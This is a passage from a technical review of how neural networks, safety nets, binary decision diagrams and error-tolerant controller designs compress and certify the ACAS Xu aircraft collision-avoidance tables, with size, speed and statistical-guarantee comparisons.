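- training on all the scores or on the winning advisory alone

This makes 120 designs, and they trained each network five times per design to reduce the influence of chance.

Networks with three to five hidden layers needed the fewest exceptions. Adding units beyond 50 to 100 per layer improved the typical network little and made results vary more between training runs. ReLU did better than the other activation functions. Christensen and colleagues think this is because its sharp bends suit the abrupt borders between advisories.

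Training on the winning advisory alone sets the network's target to 1 for the best advisory and 0 for all others, with cross-entropy as the loss. For smaller networks, this reduced the typical number of exceptions by a factor of at least ten compared with training on the scores. The comparison favours the new method, however, because Christensen and colleagues trained the score networks with plain squared error. The gap would probably be smaller with the asymmetric loss, which preserves many more of the turning advisories. Damour and colleagues found that training on the scores worked better. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to the different shape of the 2021 networks, whose layers became narrower towards the end.

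For the final system, they kept the best of the five training runs for each network:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 3 layers of 100 units | 9, with 5 layers of 100 units |
| Grid points | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Average agreement before the safety net | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

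The percentages work out to about 7,500 exceptions for HCAS (0.35% of 2,151,680) and about 813,500 for VCAS (2.23% of 36,481,185). Dividing the size of each safety net by its number of exceptions gives 214 and 285 bytes per exception, consistent with the 210 and 280 that Christensen and colleagues state.

VCAS's higher share of exceptions is surprising, because its median share in the comparison of designs was 10 to 100 times lower than that of HCAS. A few poor networks among the nine could explain the reversal, because they would raise the average but not the median. Christensen and colleagues expect that choosing a separate design for each network would reduce the size of VCAS most. They suspect that many HCAS exceptions come from the jump in the angles directly behind the aircraft, which Bak and Tran also blamed for encounter D.

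### How much memory the safety nets save

At four bytes per score, the HCAS table takes up 41 MiB and the VCAS table 1,252 MiB, so the method used by Christensen and colleagues reduces storage by factors of about nine and six, respectively. They report larger reductions, of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, because they compare both systems with a 4 GiB table, which is their estimate for ACAS Xu.

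Even these factors compare different kinds of content, because the safety nets reproduce only the winning advisories, while the tables contain all the scores. A plain list of the winning advisories would take up 0.8 MiB for HCAS and 17.4 MiB for VCAS, each less than the corresponding published safety net.

Boniol and colleagues object that the stored entries cancel part of the compression. This is clear in VCAS, where the safety net makes up 99.4% of the system's size. Most of this is overhead from the data structure used to search the entries. Each exception in VCAS consists of four numbers and an advisory, which fit into 17 bytes instead of 285. Christensen and colleagues estimate that such a format would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB, though multiplying out gives about 15 MiB. If the grid points were numbered, each exception could be stored as a grid-point number and an advisory,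 which would take four bytes, or about 3 MiB for all exceptions.

The lookup is fast enough on a workstation. Without a graphics processor, a decision takes 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, and the system has one second for each update. Aircraft computers are slower, and Christensen and colleagues don't report a test on one.

They also warn against applying their sizes to a certified product. They estimate that the full specification of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each sub-table, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. If 0.35% of these were exceptions, each sub-table would need 4.2 million entries. At five bytes per entry, the safety net for all 40 sub-tables would take up about 840 MB, more than the 512 MB of the flight management computer they use for comparison. The share of exceptions could also be higher, because the networks would have to reproduce a more complicated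 table.

### Exact advisories without exact scores

A network trained only on the winning advisory does not produce scores. Its outputs indicate how strongly it favours each advisory, not how bad a mistake would be. These outputs are enough for HCAS and VCAS, which handle one intruder in a known position, but not for ACAS Xu, which needs the scores in flight.

Training on the scores solves only part of this problem, because the safety net corrects only wrong advisories. In the earlier example of sensor uncertainty, the network picks the right advisory in both positions, so the safety net would contain neither position. The average over the two positions would still favour COC, whereas the table advises the turn.

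Engineers could also store every state in which a score is too far off or the advisories are in the wrong order, but this would make the safety net very large. For the single large ACAS Xu network of 2016, including every state with the wrong order would raise the number of entries from about 2.5 million to about 45.5 million. At five scores each, these entries would take up about 910 MB, more than seven times the target size. The scores for the remaining states would be in the right order but still not exact.

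A safety net also preserves any errors in the table, such as the faulty "do not climb" advisory in run 13 of ACAS Xa. But once the developers find an error, they can correct the table entry and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same network. This takes minutes and doesn't affect the advisory at any other grid point, whereas retraining the network could change its advice anywhere.

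## Exact compression without a neural network

A safety net makes a network's advisories exact by storing the network's mistakes. If engineers only want to reproduce the table, they can also compress it directly, without a network. Early attempts didn't shrink the ACAS Xu table enough, but in April 2026 Boniol and colleagues stored all its advisories exactly in about 12 MB. Part of this reduction comes from leaving out the scores.

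### Storing repeated parts once

Kochenderfer and Monath (2013), in *Compression of Optimal Value Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, compressed a 534 MB collision avoidance table that held a block of scores for each state. They rounded each score from four bytes to two, sorted the scores within each block, and kept a separate list of which score belonged to which action. They could then store identical blocks once. For example, if climbing scores −3 and descending −5 in one state, and climbing scores −5 and descending −3 in another, both sorted blocks are (−5, −3) and can share one copy.

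The general-purpose compression program LZMA made the data smaller still, but the computer can't read single entries from LZMA-compressed data fast enough in flight. With the merged blocks, it can go straight to the entry it needs.

Storing scores as two-byte numbers is not strictly exact. At magnitudes between 16 and 32, these numbers are 1/64 apart, so scores of −20.001 and −20.004 both become −20. Rounding never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal, and the advisory then depends on how the computer breaks the tie. In simulation, Kochenderfer and Monath found that the whole method had a negligible effect on safety.

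For ACAS Xu, the "origami" method of Julian and colleagues used larger repetitions in the table. It split the table into 25 sub-tables, one for each pair of previous and current advisories, and subtracted from each the lowest scores over all values of τ. Sub-tables whose remainders were nearly identical, or nearly mirror images, were then stored as one copy. With the strictest tolerance, 15 different sub-tables remained, which took up 813 MB.

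The loosest version used a single sub-table and took up 173 MB. Each additional sub-table added about 46 MB, so the subtracted scores accounted for about 127 MB of that total. They alone exceed the 120 MB target, so no tolerance could have brought the total down to it.

### Trees that fit the table exactly

At each node, a decision tree compares one quantity with a threshold, for example by checking whether the distance is below 5,000 feet, and follows one of two branches until it reaches a leaf with the answer. The trees that Julian and colleagues tested in 2018 changed many advisories because their depth was limited and each leaf stored the average scores of all the states that reached it.

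A tree becomes exact if the splitting continues until all the states in each leaf have the same action. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, build such trees for controllers that other programs have proved correct, since the proof applies to the tree only if the tree fits perfectly. At each node, their program chooses the split that most reduces the entropy, a measure of how mixed a group of states is:

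$$\text{entr} = -\sum_u p_u \log p_u$$

Here $p_u$ is the share of states with action $u$. The entropy is zero when all states have the same action, and splitting then stops.

One example is a heating system for ten rooms, with a table of 26,244 states. A standard exact tree has 2,703 decision nodes. In many states several actions are safe, and when the program could choose among them to keep the tree small, the tree needed only three nodes. The small tree also showed that the controller needs the temperatures of only two rooms. The ACAS Xu table allows much less of this freedom, because an exact copy has to reproduce the best advisory, not just a safe one.

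The size of an exact tree also depends on which comparisons its nodes can make. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) compresses the 418 MB table of a car's cruise control into a tree of 987 nodes using ordinary comparisons. Comparisons that use the equations of motion reduce the tree to 11 nodes without removing any permitted action.

### How a binary decision diagram works

A decision tree stores a separate copy of a branch everywhere it occurs, whereas a binary decision diagram (BDD) stores the branch once. Each BDD node tests a condition with two possible outcomes.

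Suppose that a simplified system advises a turn if the intruder is near and is also either ahead or fast, and gives COC otherwise. (Boniol and colleagues illustrate BDDs with the same logical formula.) A full tree that tests "ahead", then "fast", then "near" has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes. Its four "near" nodes lead to these advisories:

| Ahead? | Fast? | If not near | If near |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | COC | COC |
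| no | yes | COC | turn |
| yes | no | COC | turn |
| yes | yes | COC | turn |

Two rules reduce the tree to a diagram:

- If both branches of a node lead to the same place, remove the node.
- If two nodes make the same test and lead to the same places, keep only one of them.

When the intruder is neither ahead nor fast, the advisory is COC whether or not it is near, so the "near" node on that path can be removed. The other three "near" nodes are identical and merge into one. If the intruder is ahead, both branches of the "fast" node now lead to this merged node, so this "fast" node can be removed too. Three of the seven nodes remain, one for each test.

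The order of the tests affects how many nodes the diagram needs. With the order "ahead", "near", "fast", it needs four. If the intruder is ahead and near, the advisory is a turn, but if it is near and not ahead, the system still has to test whether it is fast. The two "near" nodes therefore can't merge.

The difference can be much greater in larger diagrams. *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (Bryant, 1986) gives the example of a function whose inputs form pairs and whose output is 1 if both members of at least one pair are 1. With $n$ pairs, testing the two members of each pair one after the other takes $2n+2$ nodes, including the two final answers. Testing one member of every pair before any of the partners takes $2^{n+1}$ nodes. For 15 pairs, the first order takes 32 nodes and the second takes 65,536, because the second needs a separate path for every combination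 of the first 15 inputs tested.

Bryant also proved that each function has exactly one reduced diagram for a given order. Engineers can therefore tell whether two versions of a table give the same advisories by checking whether their diagrams are identical. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so programs usually use a good one instead.

### The ACAS Xu tables as diagrams

Each of the five tables that Boniol and colleagues used, one per previous advisory, has 10 values of τ, 41 distances, 39 values for each angle and 12 for each speed. Multiplying these gives 89,799,840 states. They turned each table into a diagram in five steps:

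1. Number the grid values of each quantity and write the numbers in binary. Four bits are enough for τ and for each speed, and six for the distance and each angle, which makes 30 bits per state.
2. Use Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ in only one bit. In ordinary binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so all three bits change. In Gray code they are 010 and 110. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so this makes it easier for branches to merge.
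3. Build one diagram for each advisory, with the answer "yes" for the states in which the table gives it.
4. Check that no two of these diagrams overlap and that together they cover every state. Then remove the largest, because its advisory applies whenever the other four answer "no".
5. Join the remaining four under two extra bits that select which advisory to test.

To find an advisory, the computer goes through the joined diagram up to four times and tests at most 32 bits each time.

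For the table used after a strong right turn, the first diagram had 902,180 nodes, with the bits in the table's order. The software library CUDD then searched for a better order and reduced the diagram to 483,638 nodes, 46% fewer. The new order starts with the leading bits of the distance, angles and speeds, and ends mostly with bits of τ. Boniol and colleagues conclude that τ has little influence on the advisory, and that dividing the networks by τ, as Julian and colleagues did, may not be the best choice. The order is weak evidence that τ has little influence, since it also depends on which bits belong together. In Bryant's example, all the inputs matter equally, but their order still changes the diagram's size by a factor of 2,000.

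Boniol and colleagues converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and compared the program's output with every entry in the tables. Checking one table takes about 41 seconds at the average speed they measured on a desktop computer. The diagrams take grid values as inputs, so the computer rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point, as it does with the table. The program therefore gives the same advisory as the table between grid points too.

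### A fair comparison of sizes

The five compiled diagrams take up between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, and 11.9 MB in total. The tables take up 944 MB each and 4,720 MB in total, about 400 times as much. But the diagrams contain only the winning advisory, without the scores that the tables hold for every advisory.

A plain list with one byte for the advisory in each state would take about 90 MB per table, or 449 MB for all five. Dropping the scores therefore reduces the size by a factor of about 10, and the diagrams reduce it by a further factor of 38. With three bits per state, the list would take 168 MB for all five tables, and the diagrams would be 14 times smaller than the list. Boniol and colleagues make a similar correction and arrive at 94 MB per table, though they don't explain why they divide by ten.

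A plain list with one byte per state also uses less memory than the networks and safety nets that Christensen and colleagues built for HCAS and VCAS. For HCAS, even the networks alone are larger than the list.

The VCAS result depends on the storage format. With the simpler format that Christensen and colleagues propose, their VCAS system would be smaller than the one-byte list. At four bytes per exception, it would need about 4.5 MiB, a quarter of the size of a list with four bits per state. A network with a safety net can therefore compress advisories well, but the published version does not.

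Boniol and colleagues give a size of 65 MB or more per ACAS Xu table for a network with a safety net. They took this figure from a doctoral thesis in which one of the quantities was fixed, and didn't build a safety net for their own tables. Since the format alone can change the size by a factor of ten or more, the comparison doesn't show which method takes less space.

This table lists what each representation keeps. The sizes of the plain lists come from multiplication, not from a published test.

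| System | Representation | Size | Scores | Advisories at the grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 120 million states | Reference table | 2.4 GB | exact | exact |
| | Two bytes per score | 1.2 GB | rounded | exact except for ties |
| | Origami, strictest version | 813 MB | approximate | 0.34% changed |
| | Decision tree | up to 100 MB | approximate | more than 6% changed |
| | Single large network | 2.4 MB | approximate | about 2% changed |
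| ACAS Xu, 449 million states | Five tables | 4,720 MB | exact | exact |
| | List, one byte per state | 449 MB | none | exact |
| | List, three bits per state | 168 MB | none | exact |
| | Five decision diagrams | 11.9 MB | none | exact |
| HCAS | Table | 41 MiB | exact | exact |
| | List, one byte per state | 2.1 MiB | none | exact |
| | Networks and safety net | 4.8 MiB | none | exact |
| VCAS | Table | 1,252 MiB | exact | exact |
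| | List, one byte per state | 34.8 MiB | none | exact |
| | Networks and safety net | 222.8 MiB | none | exact |

Boniol and colleagues describe their tables, which have only about 9 million states for each combination of τ and previous advisory, as the certified ACAS Xu logic. If that is right, the certified tables are much smaller than assumed by Christensen and colleagues, who estimated 1.2 billion states per sub-table by covering the full range of speeds and distances with a grid as fine as that of HCAS.

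### How fast the diagrams run

Boniol and colleagues timed 10 million random states on a desktop computer and four small embedded boards, using the table for a previous advisory of strong right. They also put the diagram on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The times are in microseconds:

| Hardware | Network, average | Network, longest | Diagram, average | Diagram, longest |
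|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop (Intel Core i7) | 1.6 | 3,010 | 0.45 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 16,358 | 7.4 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 5,267 | 2.9 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 4,574 | 5.4 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 1,400 | 3.1 | 188 |
| FPGA (ZCU102) | – | – | 1.4 | 2.2 |

On the embedded boards, the diagram was on average 25 to 70 times faster than the networks. This is plausible because the diagram needs at most 128 simple tests per decision, while each network has about 13,000 weights to multiply.

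The longest time on the desktop computer was 2,640 microseconds. A sequence of 128 tests should not take that long, so the operating system probably interrupted the program. On the FPGA, which ran without an operating system, the longest time was 55% above the average. Such consistent timing is useful in aircraft, where engineers have to guarantee that the answer arrives in time.

Some of the other measurements are doubtful. The network's shortest time on the desktop was 9 nanoseconds, which would require more than a trillion multiplications per second, so some evaluations were probably incomplete. The full table took 123 microseconds on average, although Julian and colleagues' 2016 figures imply about 3 microseconds per lookup. Boniol and colleagues also didn't time a plain list of advisories, which needs only one memory access per decision.

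The FPGA has about 4 MB of fast memory, and the diagram used more than 70% of it. All five diagrams together would need almost three times as much fast memory as the FPGA has.

For one intruder in a known position, the difference in speed hardly matters, since even the slowest board took at most 16 milliseconds to run the network and the system has one second. Speed matters more with many intruders, but the computer then has to combine scores, and the diagrams don't contain scores.

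### Where a network still has the advantage

Scores are much harder to store in a diagram than advisories, because branches can merge only if they lead to identical results. Suppose a weak left turn scores best in three neighbouring states, with scores of −4.1, −4.0 and −3.9. The three states can share one result in a diagram of advisories but need three separate results in a diagram of scores.

Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the score of the best advisory would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. They suggest separately handling large regions where the advisory is constant, which might free enough space for the scores, but they haven't tested this.

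Algebraic decision diagrams, which can hold numbers at their ends instead of "yes" and "no", don't remove the difficulty. *APRICODD* (St-Aubin, Hoey and Boutilier) used them to solve Markov decision processes and saved time and memory by accepting approximate values. The same approach could shrink the ACAS Xu scores. If engineers rounded the scores to the nearest 0.5, no error would exceed 0.25, and the advisory could change only where the action gap is 0.5 or less. Training a network doesn't guarantee such a limit. But nobody has shown how large the diagram would be, and the networks already store approximate scores in 2.4 MB.

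Networks may also do better on tables whose regularities don't suit a diagram. Bryant proved that for multiplication, at least one bit of the result requires a diagram that grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the inputs. Whether two aircraft will pass close to each other depends on products of speeds and distances, so a much finer grid could make the diagrams grow quickly. Calculating with the quantities themselves, as a network does, can give a much smaller representation. For the cruise control, the BDD has 1,448 nodes, while the tree that uses the equations of motion has 11. Neither diagrams nor networks could compress a table with no regularities. If the five advisories were equally likely and in random order, each of the ACAS Xu tables would need at least 26 MB in any format.

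The lack of scores limits the diagrams more than Boniol and colleagues acknowledge. They write that their method supports encounters with a single intruder, but even in those encounters ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible positions, because its sensors are imperfect. The diagrams could therefore replace the table only in a system that treats the measured position as exact. Engineers could keep a network to supply the scores for averaging and use the diagrams to check its advice at single grid points, but the averaged advice would still depend on the network's approximate scores.

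## Designing the original so that small errors do no harm

The exact methods described so far preserve the table's advisories but not its scores. Engineers can instead accept errors and make the original policy tolerant of them. They first set a limit on the error, then design a policy that is safe under any error within that limit, and then show that the network stays within it. Training a network to be accurate isn't enough by itself, because a small approximation error doesn't in general guarantee that a system stays stable or respects its constraints (*Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, 2026).

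Most of this research concerns model predictive control. At every step, the controller uses a model of the system to calculate the best sequence of inputs for the next $N$ steps. It applies the first input, measures the new state and plans again. Calculating the sequence can take too long on cheap hardware. For linear systems, engineers can work out the solutions in advance and store them as regions, each with its own formula. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, as Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) note in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. A small network that reproduces the first input of each plan avoids both calculating the full sequence at every step and storing the regions.

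### Planning with room for error

Suppose that the water in a tank must stay below 100 cm, and that the controller sets the inflow once a minute. The network's errors can raise or lower the level by up to 1 cm per minute compared with the plan. The designers therefore tighten the limit by 1 cm for each minute that the plan looks ahead:

| Minutes ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
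| Highest level allowed in the plan | 99 cm | 98 cm | 97 cm | 96 cm | 95 cm |

After one minute, the real level is at most 100 cm. The rest of the old plan is still allowed, because the upper bound on its second step has risen from 98 cm to 99 cm, the limit for one minute ahead. The controller can therefore always find a new plan, as long as each plan ends in a region where a simple backup controller can hold the level.

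In other systems, an early error can grow as the system moves on. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the input, $L_u$ the most that a unit of input error can change the next state, and $L_x$ the factor by which a difference between two states can grow in one step. After $n$ steps, the real state is at most

$$r_n = L_u\,\varepsilon\,\big(1 + L_x + L_x^2 + \dots + L_x^{\,n-1}\big)$$

away from the plan. In the tank, $L_x = 1$ and the deviation grows by the same amount each minute. In a drone example by Alsmeier and colleagues, $L_x$ is 1.05, and after 29 steps the deviation can reach 9.4 metres of altitude. The plan has to keep that distance from both ends of the permitted range, which shrinks it by 31%. A more tolerant controller is therefore also a more cautious one, and a limit that is too generous may leave no plan at all.

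### Testing whether the network stays within the limit

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues combined this design with a statistical test. Their example is a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, whose controller sets the coolant flow between 0 and 2. They chose an error limit of 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of that range. An earlier robust design would have allowed an error of only $10^{-41}$, which no training could achieve.

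They trained a small network on 1.6 million solved states, then simulated the reactor under the network's control from random starting states. A run passed if the network's control input differed from the original controller's by no more than the limit at every step. They tested whole runs because the states within a run depend on each other, while runs from separate random starts are independent.

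Hoeffding's inequality then turns the share of passes into a guarantee. If $\tilde\mu$ is the share of passes in $p$ runs and $\mu$ is the true probability of a pass, then

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|\tilde\mu - \mu| \ge h\,\big] \le 2e^{-2ph^2}$$

for any margin $h$. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed, so about 45 failed. For a confidence of 99%, the right-hand side must equal 0.01, which gives $h = 0.0087$. The true probability of a pass is then at least 0.9987 − 0.0087 = 0.99.

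The network took 3 milliseconds per decision. The original controller took 0.71 seconds, about seven times the 0.1-second interval between decisions. Preparing the network took about 500 hours on one computer.

This kind of test needs many samples to support a low failure rate. If every run passes, Hoeffding's inequality requires $p = \ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon_f^2)$ runs for a failure rate of $\varepsilon_f$ at confidence $1-\delta$. A direct calculation needs far fewer. If the true failure rate were $\varepsilon_f$ or more, the chance of $p$ passes in a row would be at most $(1-\varepsilon_f)^p$, so it is enough to make this smaller than $\delta$:

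| Failure rate to rule out, at 99% confidence | Runs without a failure, Hoeffding | Runs without a failure, direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26,500 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.65 million | 4,603 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26.5 billion | 460,500 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many runs because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, however rare failures are. A calculation designed for counts of passes and failures would give an upper bound of about 0.2% on the failure rate from the same 34,980 runs and 45 failures. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review of the field, describes several later methods that also rely on Hoeffding's inequality.

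The guarantee holds only for starting states drawn in the same way as in the test. It allows up to 1% of them to fail, and these could all lie in one region. A reactor that usually starts in that region would fail much more than 1% of the time. The confidence level assumes a single test of a fixed size, but Hertneck and colleagues add runs and repeat the test until it passes, which makes it more likely to pass by chance. And if the real reactor behaves differently from the model, the simulated runs are weak evidence of how it will behave. A run that exceeds the error limit isn't necessarily unsafe, though, so the real share of safe runs may be higher than the test indicates.

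### Replacing the test with a proof

Newer work aims for an error limit that holds in every state. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) sets the limit before training and gives conditions under which no later test is needed. Alsmeier and colleagues extended this kind of guarantee to controllers whose input may jump in some places.

Their argument uses Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Take a state $x$ and the nearest training state $x^*$. Between the two, neither the controller's output nor the network's can change by more than its Lipschitz constant times the distance, so

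$$\text{error at } x \;\le\; \text{error at } x^* + (L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}})\,\lVert x - x^*\rVert$$

If the training states lie close enough together, the limit holds everywhere between them.

The test used a simulated reactor with four state variables and an error limit of 0.05, a tenth of the input range. The controller's Lipschitz constant was about 3.15, and training kept the network's below 3.5. Allowing an error of 0.01 at the training states left 0.04 for the states between them, so every state had to be within 0.04 / (3.15 + 3.5) = 0.006 of a training state, which took 6.4 million training states. In 16,000 decisions from 100 new starting states, the largest error was 0.00086, about a sixtieth of the limit, and no constraint was violated. The network was 35 times as fast as the original controller.

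The proof is valid only if the Lipschitz constants are not too low. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the controller's constant from its slope at 10,000 points, so they may have missed a steeper slope elsewhere. The training state must also lie in the same smooth region of the controller as $x$, and they have no general way to check this. With four state variables, halving the permitted distance multiplies the number of training states by 16, to about 100 million.

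*Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* reports that earlier researchers could exactly compute the largest error and the error's Lipschitz constant for controllers with piecewise linear formulas.

### Could a decision table tolerate errors?

These methods suit a controller that sets a continuous quantity, such as a flow, where a small error in the quantity has a small effect. ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories, and giving "strong left" instead of "strong right" is a large error. The limit on error would have to apply to the scores, where an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in each score can change the advisory only if the action gap is at most $2\varepsilon$.

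Designers could allow for such changes when they calculate the table. Ordinary dynamic programming assumes that the system will always choose the best advisory later. A tolerant version would assume that it chooses the worst of the advisories within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. In the invented state where a weak turn scores −4, a strong turn −5 and clear of conflict (COC) −10, a network with an error limit of 0.5 could choose either turn. The tolerant version would therefore value the state at −5 instead of −4, and the values of earlier states would include the loss. On average, and under the table's own model of flight, any network within the limit would do at least as well as this table predicts. However, the score would still mix collisions with unnecessary turns, and the network would have to stay within the limit everywhere, including where the scores change abruptly.

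None of the ACAS Xu studies described so far calculated such a table. Julian and Kochenderfer came closest when they recalculated the HCAS table to make its networks tolerate small deviations in the turn rate.

### When errors in one direction are safe

For some quantities, only errors in one direction are dangerous. For example, a system that warns pilots of a runway overrun uses an estimate of the aircraft's braking distance. An estimate that is too long may cause an unnecessary warning, but one that is too short may let the aircraft leave the runway. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) therefore defines a network as safe if it overestimates the reference model with high probability.

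To achieve this, they add a fixed distance to every estimate. They compare the network with the reference model on a separate set of samples and use the largest underestimate as the shift. In this invented example, it is 30 metres:

| Reference model | Network | Network after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 m | 1,210 m | 1,240 m |
| 1,500 m | 1,470 m | 1,500 m |
| 1,800 m | 1,795 m | 1,825 m |

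The shifted network passes by construction on the samples that determine the shift, so those samples can't also serve as an ordinary test of it. Ducoffe and colleagues solved this with a bound that holds for all possible shifts at once, including the one they pick afterwards. The bound comes from Bernstein's inequality, which is much tighter than Hoeffding's when failures are rare.

*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), a talk about research at Airbus, gives results for an industrial braking model. Before the shift, the networks underestimated the distance in 53–55% of cases. After a shift set using 181,000 samples, the rate was guaranteed to be at most 0.04%, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the samples were misleading. Hoeffding's inequality would have given a bound of about 0.8%. The shift raised the mean squared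 error from 5.3–5.7 to 94–142. The error of 94 came from a network whose loss function already included an estimate of the shift.

This guarantee also depends on how the engineers draw the samples. Ducoffe notes that certification authorities require a domain larger than the one in which aircraft operate. If heavy landings on icy runways made up 0.04% of the samples, the network could underestimate every one of them and the guarantee would still hold.

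Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, removed the remaining probability of underestimation for functions that never decrease when an input increases, such as braking distance as a function of speed. Suppose an aircraft needs 900 metres to stop from 110 knots. If the network already gives at least 900 metres at 100 knots, and its output never decreases as speed increases, it can't underestimate anywhere between the two speeds. Non-negative weights and a suitable activation function ensure that the output never decreases.

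They tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs:

| Network | Typical error (root mean square) | Share of test cases overestimated | Proved for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.3 | 65.1% | no |
| Ordinary training on targets raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | no |
| Non-decreasing network | 309.3 | 100% | yes |

Training with a guarantee made the typical error almost 100 times as large as with ordinary training, though Gauffriau and colleagues judged the result acceptable for its purpose. The error was only slightly larger than when the targets were raised without a proof.

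### Why turn advisories have no safe direction

Raising all five scores equally doesn't change which advisory ACAS Xu gives, because the order of the advisories stays the same. Lowering only the score of COC would make the system turn more often, but turning isn't always the cautious choice. In encounter B, the turn caused the near mid-air collision (NMAC). Favouring left over right would help in some encounters and cause collisions in others.

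The asymmetric loss used by Julian and colleagues treats some errors as harmless, but which errors those are depends on the best advisory in each state. Turning this into a fixed correction would require already knowing the best advisory in every state.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates a related quantity, the smallest distance from danger that the aircraft can still guarantee if it does everything right from now on. This safety value is positive if the aircraft can stay safe and negative if it can't. Underestimating it is safe because the system then acts early, but overestimating it may let the aircraft enter a state it can't escape.

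### Learned safety values

Networks can learn safety values for systems with too many variables for a grid. The correct value obeys a known equation, so engineers can check how badly a network violates the equation without knowing the correct value. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, used an automatic solver to prove a limit on this violation. If the network's error at the final time $T$ is at most $\varepsilon_1$ and the violation never exceeds $\varepsilon_2$, the error at time $t$ is at most

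$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T - t)$$

For example, with limits of 0.01 and 0.02 and three seconds left, the true value is within 0.07 of the network's output. The system can then treat a state as safe only if that output is above 0.07. Whenever the solver finds a state that breaks a limit, the network trains on more samples from around that state. The published case study is a point moving along a line, with position and speed as the only variables.

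Two other methods use statistical limits, which are easier to obtain for larger systems. Feng, Qiu and Bansal, in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), subtract an error margin derived from random samples, so that at most a chosen share of the states still labelled safe are unsafe. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) divides the states into safe, unsafe and undetermined, and puts every state whose value is smaller than the possible error into the undetermined group. With high probability, it then misclassifies no states. More computation makes the undetermined group smaller but can't eliminate it, because it doesn't reduce one part of the error.

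In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) try to train the network so that its errors make states look less safe than they are, not more. They prove that a function can satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still be wrong, and that its errors always make states look safer than they are. They therefore train on an inequality that keeps the value at or below the true one wherever the network classifies a state as safe. The network computes the value by subtracting a non-negative amount from the current distance to the nearest obstacle. Training rewards it for classifying more states as safe and penalises it for violating the inequality.

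The first test used a simulated vehicle that can turn but not stop, much like an aircraft seen from above, among stationary obstacles. In nine types of scene, the network recognised 97–99.9% of the safe states, and none of the vehicles that started in these states collided. All six competing methods classified some unsafe states as safe or had collisions. The new network failed only in some scenes with more than six obstacles close by.

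They also tested a drone with ten state variables. In this table, the first figure is the share of known safe states that the network recognised, and the second is the share of flights from supposedly safe states that ended in a collision:

| Method | Few obstacles | Many obstacles | Large room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and Xiao | 99.5%, 0.004% | 79.3%, 0.16% | 96.4%, 0.025% |
| DeepReach, trained separately for each scene | 100%, 0.10% | 99.7%, 0.29% | 99.8%, 13.2% |

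In unfamiliar scenes, the new network mostly became too cautious, while DeepReach continued to classify almost every safe state as safe and had more collisions. The new network still had some collisions, and Jang and Xiao claim no formal guarantee, because training penalises violations of the inequality without ruling them out. Their model also leaves out disturbances, so it doesn't cover a late pilot response or an intruder that turns unexpectedly.

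## From the checked network to an approved aircraft system

Proofs and comparisons apply to the network as engineers analysed it. Before it can be used in flight, they have to turn it into code for an aircraft computer, which may calculate slightly different scores. An aviation authority then has to accept the evidence, but the usual evidence for aircraft software doesn't suit trained weights.

### Why the same weights can give different advisories

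Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common four-byte format keeps about seven. The computer rounds after every operation, so the order of the operations can change the result.

In this invented example, the computer keeps only four digits. The score of a turn is 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 1000, and clear of conflict (COC) scores 0.5.

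| Calculation | Sum before subtracting 1000 | Score of the turn | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1000.8 | 0.8 | turn |
| From left to right | 1000, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding | 0 | COC |
| Small numbers first | 1001, because 1000.8 rounds up | 1 | turn |

The last two programs use the same weights and round correctly at every step. Compilers, graphics processors and fast mathematical libraries reorder sums like this to save time.

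Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs where this makes a proof false. They used networks that classify images and the verifier MIPVerify, which had claimed that no small change to certain images could alter their class. The search has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just makes this claim. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would lose the claim.
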